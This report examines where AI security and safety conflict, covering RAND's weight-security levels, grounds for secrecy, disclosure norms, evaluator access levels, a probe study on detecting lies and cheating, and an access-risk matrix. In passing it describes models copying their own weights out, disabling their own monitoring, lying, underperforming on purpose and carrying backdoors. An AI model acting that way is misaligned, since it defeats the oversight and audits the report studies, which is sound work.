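# Where AI security and AI safety conflict inside one risk program

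## What AI security and AI safety teams do, and why their rules can conflict

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do both AI security and AI safety work. AI security protects a company's models, methods and systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. AI safety work aims to find and reduce the harm a model could do through misuse, through errors, or by acting against its developers' intentions.

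Companies usually treat AI security and AI safety as parts of one risk program. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares them. Under most of these policies, the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. When a model comes close, the company strengthens its protection against theft and its safeguards on use. Eleven of the twelve policies cover theft of the model, and all twelve cover accountability, meaning some oversight of whether the company follows its policy. So a company often promises, in one policy, to let fewer people near its models and to let somebody check them.

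AI security teams mainly protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting bugs in outdated software to bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. The thieves might be criminals, industrial spies, foreign intelligence services or the company's own staff. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insider risk, the danger from a company's own staff, is serious. A security team succeeds when an attacker of a given strength tries and fails. This is hard to observe because the most capable intruders tend to stay undetected for years, so the team also hires people to attack the company and looks at how far they get.

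A safety team may have no human adversary, because harm can come from the model itself as well as from a user with bad intentions. The team succeeds when it knows what the model can do and tends to do, and when the safeguards work, so an alarming discovery counts as good work. Its findings also have to convince people outside the company, which is hard for an in-house team. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They want evaluators independent of the developer to verify its claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information".

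The two teams therefore treat the release of sensitive information differently. A security team considers it a loss unless someone can show otherwise, while a safety team places little value on a finding that nobody outside the company can check.

### Where the two agree

Safety depends directly on security because a developer's filters and monitoring run on the developer's own computers, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. RAND lists only two other things the thief needs: the computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that a company that regrets releasing a model can switch off public access and stop its own staff from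 using it. But once the weights exist, someone can steal them, even if all training has ended.

The two teams' aims also overlap when the threat is the model itself. Safety researchers worry that a model pursuing its own goals might copy its weights to machines outside the company. To a security team, this resembles theft by a disloyal employee with unusual skills, and limits on how much data can leave the servers help guard against both.

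Security sometimes calls for sharing information, because defenders can learn from break-ins at other companies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports what more than twenty leaders and experts in industry, government and research think the field most needs. Trusted channels for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence came second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI companies, but they do not list incident sharing among the recommendations that match its services. The experts mostly had in mind sharing among people who already trust one another, which is much more limited than publication.

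### One unreleased model, two sets of rules

Suppose a company has trained a model and uses it only in-house, to write code for its own research. An outside evaluator wants to know whether the model would sabotage that research if it had the chance. The evaluator asks for a version without the usual refusals, a way to inspect the model's internals while it works, the training records, and interviews with the staff who trained it.

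The evaluator has good reason to ask now. METR argues that testing shortly before release comes too late for several of the worst dangers. Thieves can take an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model can act against its developers during training or internal use. The public may not even know that the model exists. METR concludes that independent experts should scrutinise how the company handles these risks. It concedes, however, that transparency "does sometimes trade off against security" and that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection.

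The head of security has good grounds too. Under the need-to-know rule, people get only the information their task requires, but the evaluator's task seems to require nearly everything. Each request adds a person, an account or a machine that an attacker could target. According to the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which relays press reports, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 by using access the company had given an outside contractor. The group got in on the day Anthropic began a limited release. The contractor was not a safety evaluator, but an attacker could use an evaluator's access in the same way.

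If the company refuses access, nobody outside can check the model during a period when it may already be dangerous. If it agrees, the model becomes somewhat easier to steal, and a stolen model is also a safety disaster. Both people in this example are trying to prevent the same kind of harm, so citing "risk" in general won't settle their disagreement. The answer depends on how a particular kind of access affects each danger.

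### RAND's five security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who might attack. RAND defined five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should stop. The figures below describe the upper limit of a single attacking operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints them from the original.

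| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable hacker, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with significant access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
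| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's definitions promise less at the higher security levels. A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" its attackers, while a system at SL5 need only be one that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, later used IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to propose a national effort to reach it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 in 2026, with some measures from SL4, but this is one commentator's estimate and outsiders have little evidence to test it against.

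RAND suggests security measures for each level, and some of them conflict with safety work well before SL5. At SL3, it would let no more than 100 people run flexible operations on the weights through an interface that limits output, no more than 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 make copies. RAND also notes that popular software for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, breaks the SL3 rules because it gives full access to the weights, so the rules affect even the company's own safety researchers. For sufficiently capable models, SL3 also rules out any separate channel that bypasses the normal limits and monitoring, but an evaluator looking for the worst a model can do may well ask for one.

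At SL4, third parties can no longer get any access to the weights or to the protected machines that hold them. The security team can veto product and workplace decisions, and the company puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals, which, read literally, include outside oversight. An evaluator could still question the model and study its answers, but this is the shallowest of several kinds of access. RAND does not present its lists of measures as binding, and its experts disagreed most over the costly measures at SL4 and SL5. Some thought weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A company that took the stricter view would have to count every evaluator toward that limit.

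Methods are harder to secure than weights, which are a large file in a known place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Some of these fit into a few sentences, and staff can give them away at a conference or a party. The main defence is therefore to divide knowledge into compartments and let few people see more than one. At level 4 the company also reviews what employees publish and post. These rules affect oversight even more directly than the rules for weights, because they restrict what people can say and write, which could include an evaluator's report or an employee's warning. But the same framework includes protected channels for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards, so evidently not every disclosure counts as a leak.

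Strict secrecy can also harm the side that keeps it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours very tight security for a government-backed AI project, but says it would probably hurt recruitment and slow research. It also says that Cold War secrecy kept people from checking facts, which fed panics such as the American fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. A safety team that cannot discuss its findings with anyone else could similarly become confident in wrong conclusions.

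### Three reasons for keeping something secret

Companies have at least three reasons for secrecy, and the reasons justify quite different amounts of it. Companies often give several of them together, as if they all justified the same amount.

The strongest reason to withhold information from outsiders is that it might help an attacker, such as the layout of a network, the names of people who can access the weights, or a working method for bypassing a safeguard. This applies even to honest outsiders, because a thief could break into their laptops. But it justifies withholding specific details much more than it justifies withholding conclusions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) holds that developers can publish general details about a model's risks without undermining security, especially where other models have already shown the same risks.

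A developer may withhold information, such as a training recipe, because it might help a competitor. A rival firm and a foreign government may want the same recipe, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defend protecting it on both commercial and security grounds. But an evaluator who sells no models and has signed a confidentiality agreement isn't a competitor, so this is mainly a reason not to publish the information, and a much weaker reason to deny the evaluator access. The argument also weakens with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks, and others for years.

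A company might also withhold information that could embarrass it or expose it to a lawsuit, such as a failed safety test or a warning that managers ignored. Companies have little incentive to state this reason openly, so outsiders mostly have to infer it when neither of the other reasons fits. That is difficult because, as Brundage and colleagues write, public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The worry about lawsuits can be reasonable, since a court might read a tentative finding as an admission. But it concerns the company's interests rather than the public's, and overseers often most need the facts that would most embarrass a developer.

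A single sentence in a report can raise all three concerns. Suppose it states that a model switched off its own monitoring, explains how, and describes the training method that probably caused the behaviour. The explanation would help an attacker, the training method would help a competitor, and the fact that it happened would mostly embarrass the company. An editor who considers these concerns separately can remove the explanation and the training method but still publish the fact, instead of cutting the whole sentence as an editor who treats them as one concern would. The test for each case below is which of the three concerns applies to what the company withheld, and whether withholding less would have been enough.

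### Kerckhoffs's principle

People in computer security have argued about secrecy for much longer than people in AI have, and two of their ideas come up constantly in the AI debate. The older one dates from 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy learns its design, so that only the key has to stay secret. Few people need to hold a key, and they can change it in a minute, whereas many people know the design and replacing it takes years.

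Much of AI security fits Kerckhoffs's principle well. Rules such as "two people must approve every change to this code" work just as well when the attacker has read them. RAND published its whole list of measures, and at SL3 it wants the hired attackers to have employee credentials and see the system's design and code, so that a defence cannot pass the test just because the attackers don't know how it works. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also says that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. If a company refuses even to outline its protections, claiming that doing so would defeat them, the principle gives outsiders a reason to doubt those protections.

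The principle forbids relying on secrecy, but it does not require anyone to publish a design. A defender may still keep details secret as an extra obstacle. RAND recommends this at SL4, where the company treats significant parts of its weight-security system as sensitive.

A more serious difficulty is that the weights are themselves the secret, like the key to a cipher, and they make a very bad key. They are enormous, the company must use them constantly to earn anything, and replacing them after a theft does not help because the thief's copy still works. Training a replacement is also expensive (RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models). An examiner can reach a firm verdict on a cipher by studying everything except the key, but an evaluator who wants to know why a model behaves as it does may need to examine the weights themselves.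 Kerckhoffs's principle therefore supports openness about how a company guards its model but gives almost no guidance on who may examine the weights.

### Coordinated disclosure

The other idea is coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a product first tells the party that can fix it, then tells the public after a set period. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports for decades, has traditionally allowed 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, made 90 days a common standard, with a much shorter limit when attackers are already using the flaw. The delay gives the company time to work on a fix before publication alerts attackers, and the deadline keeps it from ignoring the report indefinitely.

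Responsible disclosure applies unchanged to ordinary software flaws at an AI company, and RAND expects, as early as SL2, a program that rewards outsiders for finding bugs. The disclosure time limits may need revision. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a working attack fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026, and at that speed 90 days is a long time to leave a flaw open. METR applies the same approach to dangerous abilities, arguing that responsible disclosure of what a model can do doesn't require announcing it immediately.

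Flaws in AI models can be harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code in days, but a model's tendency to deceive its users lies somewhere in its weights. Further training may remove it, or may only hide it in the situations the developer thought to test. Other companies' models may share the flaw, so there may be no single company to notify. A dangerous ability may also not be a flaw in the ordinary sense, since the knowledge that helps a model design a vaccine can also help it design a pathogen. If the disclosure deadline arrives before a fix exists, the finder must either publish a weakness that anyone can exploit or let the deadline pass, which takes the pressure off the company.

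Coordinated disclosure also assumes that the party told first wants to solve the problem. This is usually true of a product bug, or becomes true as the deadline approaches. It is less certain when the finding concerns the company's own conduct, such as a test it skipped or an incident it understated. Advance notice then gives the company time to correct errors but also to suppress the finding, and the outcome depends heavily on who has the final say over publication.

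## How much access a safety audit needs

The access a company gives an evaluator limits what the evaluator can find. People usually describe this access by how far into the model it reaches. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which uses some of the model's weights to turn the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. At the end, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a raw score, called a logit, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and picks a token.

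### From outputs to internals

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. This can still include much more than a customer gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several forms of black-box access: testing before release, copies of the model saved during training, the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), the ability to switch off input and output filters, and a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator with all of these can look for dangerous abilities, search for prompts that get past the refusals, and estimate how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed.

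Black-box testing can show that a model has a failure but can't prove that it has none, however many queries the evaluator runs. For example, if a model has a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they made them.

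Grey-box access adds some internal information. Charnock and colleagues include logits, token probabilities, some activations, and fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts. A black-box evaluator could ask a thousand times and never see it, while one with token probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the developer's training has suppressed but not removed. But the evaluator still sees only the internals the developer exposes, and may have to search for failures largely by trial and error.

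White-box access lets an evaluator inspect the whole model, including its weights and gradients. Gradients show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output, so the evaluator can calculate which changes push the model towards a failure. The evaluator can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it did not. Finding nothing in the model's activations that reveals whether the user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that the problem is absent. Methods for reading activations remain imperfect, though, and even a perfect view of one model would not show how the company trained it or what other models the company has.

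Access labels such as "grey-box" are not used consistently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues treat it as a grey-box one, so a company and an evaluator could agree on "grey-box access" and mean different things. It would be safer for them to agree on a list of permitted operations.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any white-box analysis through an interface on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. So an evaluator may need white-box methods without needing to hold the weights, a distinction people often miss when they argue about access. Building such an interface is an open research problem, partly because a user could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of outputs.

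### Documents, training records and staff

An evaluator also needs information that the model doesn't contain. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an effective evaluation requires sufficient access to both the system and its context. Casper and colleagues call access to the context "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

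Evaluators need some of this information to run the technical tests properly. A developer may have spent weeks or months finding the settings needed to fine-tune a model well. An evaluator who has to guess them may fine-tune badly and wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A model may also fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because its standing instructions forbid it, and reading those instructions helps the evaluator tell which. Internal test reports can show whether a company's reassuring results came only from tests with the safeguards switched on.

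A safety audit also needs information about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, the public model may be well controlled while an internal research version has much broader permissions. The same weights may also become riskier after an engineer connects a new tool or loosens a filter. White-box access to the public model would not reveal the internal one. To find it, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of how the company uses its computing power, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs. They also want auditors to interview staff, which can show whether people follow the written rules.

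Evaluators also need time to use the access they get. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and that extra documents are much less useful because nobody has time to use them.

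### The argument over black-box audits

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. When they wrote in January 2024, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and limited documents. They argued that this was too little for a rigorous audit, and that readers cannot interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditor had.

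In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argued that an audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works whatever the model's internal design, lets an auditor query the system repeatedly, and carries less risk than stronger access. They also wrote that its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. They did not settle when an auditor needs more, so the two papers disagree less than one might expect.

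*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three ways for outsiders to confirm a developer's work without access to the model's weights: rerunning selected tests, reviewing the test methods, and reviewing the argument that leads from the evidence to the conclusion. The Forum adds that exact replication may be infeasible where it would reveal sensitive information or depends on infrastructure that a company cannot share securely. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI by default gives outsiders models that are public or ready for release, and provides helpful-only models or non-public information when an evaluation requires them.

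OpenAI's best example is gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then asked outsiders to review the methods and results instead of repeating the work. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI's reason for not asking for independent tests was that few people outside large AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run them, not that the tests would be a security risk. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that reviewing methods cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests.

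### Measuring the exchange rate

For years both sides argued mostly from which techniques each kind of access allows. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, set out to measure how much each kind is worth. (Cen also co-wrote the 2024 defence of black-box access.) They simulated auditors with "probes", small neural networks that they trained on labelled examples to answer one question about a target model. They then varied three resources:

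- access, meaning how many of the target's layers the probe could see;
- data, meaning how many queries or transcripts it had;
- compute, which here means only the size of the probe, counted in parameters.

They ran every combination 64 times and drew contour lines through the combinations that scored equally well. Where a line connects low access and plentiful data to high access and little data, an auditor can substitute one for the other, and the line shows how much of one is needed to replace a given amount of the other.

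The easiest task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The targets were 1,650 small classifiers trained on synthetic data. Each estimate used 4 to 100 queries and a probe with 500 to 200,000 parameters. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large, but more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from more access makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs.

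In a harder task, the auditor had to catch a cheating developer. The auditor queried 1,500 small classifiers on one input, and the developer sometimes substituted the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data or compute they had. On average, adding the logit raised the score by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The average with all of this access was only about 0.69, although it includes probes that had a single query to learn from. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

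The last task was to detect lies by four language models with published weights: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The models were instructed either to be truthful or to deceive, then judged whether simple statements were true. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instruction. They had between about 1,200 and 30,000 parameters and were trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts. Access ranged from the reply's text, to a summary of its token probabilities, to the model's activations at six depths.

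Nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts, and a much simpler statistical method did about as well as the best probes.

The average exchange rate was unfavourable to the auditor without internal access. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, probes scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts they scored 0.98. The average hides large differences between models, as these scores for the largest probes show:

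| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and probabilities, 3,000 | With one hidden layer, 100 | With one hidden layer, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

For Gemma, 3,000 transcripts without the hidden layer were as good as 100 with it. For Mistral, they were better than 100 with the layer, but only as good as 180. For Llama and Qwen, they were worse than 100 with the layer, and for Qwen they were much worse. These comparisons also rely on token probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. With only the text of the replies, 3,000 transcripts did not match 100 with a hidden layer for any model, although Gemma's nearly did. An auditor would not know beforehand which of these patterns a new model would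 follow.

The high scores fell sharply when the probes were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. Some of the new lies were deliberately wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, and on these the probes did no better than guessing for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). For probes with access to hidden layers, training on more transcripts made performance on the new lies slightly worse on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were learning features specific to one type of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

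More access also sometimes made the probes worse. On the multiple-choice lies, probes for Llama and Mistral did best with token probabilities and got worse when they also used hidden layers. Full access still beat the reply's text alone in all eight pairings of model and new lie type for which the paper gives both scores. The score rose most, from 0.41 to 0.68, on Mistral's false claims not to know an answer.

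### Whether data can replace access that security refuses

How much access a safety audit needs depends on whether the outputs contain what the evaluator is looking for. If they do, as with the fairness gap, a company can refuse access to internals and offer more queries instead, with little harm to the audit. If the worry is that the company might answer dishonestly, extra queries don't help an evaluator who sees only predictions. That result also weakens Cen and Alur's point about faithfulness, which holds only if the outputs come from the system the public will use. Lie detection falls in between, because data makes up for some of the missing access for some models.

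The study partly supports the developers' objection that most checks need no weights. None of its tasks used weights. For three of the four language models, one layer of activations gave nearly all the benefit, and a developer could compute those activations on its own servers and send only the results. But auditors without weights can still use activations, and audits that used only outputs did badly on two of the three tasks. A company that withholds both weights and activations therefore needs a separate reason for withholding the activations.

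The study also doesn't show that auditors can always do without weights. Goyal and colleagues tested access only up to activations and list weights and training data as future work. They also cite an earlier experiment in which teams competed to find an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, and a team limited to ordinary query access did not. Since the successful team had both, the result doesn't show which one it needed.

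The study is less useful for judging whether a model has a dangerous ability, which is the question most company policies address. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what the institute found it needed for high-quality tests: a helpful-only model as well as the release version, safeguards it can turn off, and fine-tuning through an interface. Most of these are different versions of the model, so they don't fit on a scale from outputs to deeper layers. Sending more queries to a model that refuses to answer may mostly produce more refusals. And because "compute" in the study means the size of a probe, the results don't show what an evaluator could gain by using far more compute to run the model itself, for instance in an automated search for jailbreaks.

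Data can also be a form of access. Goyal and colleagues trained the probes that detected cheating using about 1,050 other models whose internals they could access and whose manipulated responses they had labelled. An evaluator at a frontier developer has perhaps one model and no such labels, and might need the developer's help to produce them. But the scores are a lower bound on what an evaluator could achieve with each set of resources, since a better method might do more with the same access.

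### What counts as "appropriate" access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Charnock and colleagues try to define it. Their main argument for more access is that it reduces false negatives, cases in which an evaluation misses a dangerous ability. They attribute these to sampling that cannot cover the range of possible inputs, evaluators who mistake a refusal for an inability, models that underperform on purpose, and deadlines too short for the custom tests that would reveal an ability. False negatives matter more than ordinary errors because a company may release a model because of them. Better access can also reduce false alarms by giving evaluators more context and time to repeat a test.

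They propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before, and match them to three standards that the Code uses:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, saved checkpoints, chain of thought and switchable filters | Standing instructions, sensitive topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "best practice" |
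| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, filter responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings for tools and sampling | At least 20 business days | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: all activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct study of the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, rules for staff access | More than 20 business days | "more innovative" |

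Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 a significant jump in ability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluation. They read the Code as requiring its signatories to provide at least AL1, which already goes well beyond the week or less that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" and think it would add little security risk. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

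This is an interpretation of the Code, and the paper says that others could read it differently. It draws on published accounts of current access, earlier papers and conversations with experts, and does not measure how many dangerous abilities each level of access would catch. It also says that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", which seems to contradict the idea of an exchange rate. But it mostly compares model access with documents and time, while Goyal and colleagues compared model access with queries and probe size. The paper gives the example of a backdoor, which evaluators would struggle to find with black-box access even if they had the full training data. The cheating-developer task supports the general point that some things don't show in the outputs.

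### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues begin by asking how confident an audit's readers should be. Their AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whatever it is, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | What the evaluator must see | What it can catch | What it may still miss |
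|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through black-box access, with chain of thought and logits; some internal documents; the company's written assurances | Abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs and data; computing records; incident history; staff in several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas it didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
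| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; relevant internal communications; any system, process or decision it chooses | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and deployment settings; tamper-evident records; sites on short notice, with several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

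An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could say that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. To reach the second conclusion, an auditor needs access to people and records at least as much as it needs deeper access to the model.

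Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. If companies and funders invested enough, they thought AAL-2 might be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

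Casper co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 paper on access levels, so these proposals don't independently confirm the earlier case against black-box audits. Several of the other authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would presumably carry out such audits. Still, the table shows that a company that allows only black-box access and chooses the documents itself can get an honest AAL-1 conclusion, but that conclusion is not evidence that the company has hidden nothing.

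The upper levels also conflict with RAND's SL4 rule against third-party access to the weights and the machines that hold them. An interface that never releases the weights might provide much of the model access in AAL-3, depending on how strictly a security team reads that rule. AAL-4 includes inspecting the weights, so a company could not meet both AAL-4 and SL4 as written.

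## The security cost of letting evaluators in

When a company gives an outside evaluator access to its model, it also takes on the security problems of the evaluator's staff, accounts and laptops. The staff may have things that few of the company's own employees have, such as a version of the model without refusals or a list of its known weaknesses. Many evaluators are small organisations, so an attacker who can't get past the company's defences may be able to get past theirs. Each new evaluator adds to the risk, since a mistake at any one of them may be enough to let an attacker in.

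### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines which kinds of access create which risks. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published it with support from Google. The paper draws on three online workshops in late 2025 and separate consultations, with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations, government, civil society and cybersecurity. It covers closed models and independent evaluators, but not regulators or the police.

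In the matrix, theft means getting a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by "distillation", which is training a new model on the original's answers. Rebuilding means learning enough about how the company made the model to make a similar one. Tampering means changing the model, and a safeguard bypass means getting around its refusals without changing it. Weaponisation means using the model's abilities to do real harm, and lingering access is access that outlasts the evaluation.

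A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, and an attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps an attacker noticeably, and a low rating means it helps only a little or indirectly. A dash means Hurel and colleagues judged the risk not applicable.

| Access | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Safeguard bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
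|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
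| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Even sending queries carries a medium risk of theft, because a thief could use an evaluator's account to collect answers for distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models through the ordinary customer interface. Queries also carry a high risk of safeguard bypass, because the pattern of a model's refusals shows where its safeguards are weak.

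Reading internals is the only type of access rated high for theft risk, since anyone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. It is also rated high for accidental exposure, which could happen if someone left a file of weights in badly configured cloud storage.

Changing internals, which includes fine-tuning, has four high ratings, more than any other row. An attacker could plant a backdoor or remove the safety training, and the change would last and affect everyone who later used that model. If the evaluator works on a separate copy that the company deletes afterwards, tampering won't reach customers, although a copy without its refusals would be worth stealing.

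Configuration, meaning the model's standing instructions and settings, has no high ratings, but someone who knows the instructions can design attacks around them. Training data is rated high for helping someone rebuild the model, because the data and the methods for preparing it together come close to a recipe. Evaluation results describe what a model can do and where its defences failed, so accidental exposure could do a lot of damage.

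Connected tools, such as a program that runs the model's code, have only two ratings. One is high because a backdoor could let an attacker keep coming back. Computing infrastructure is the only type of access rated in every column, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the hardest to detect and revoke.

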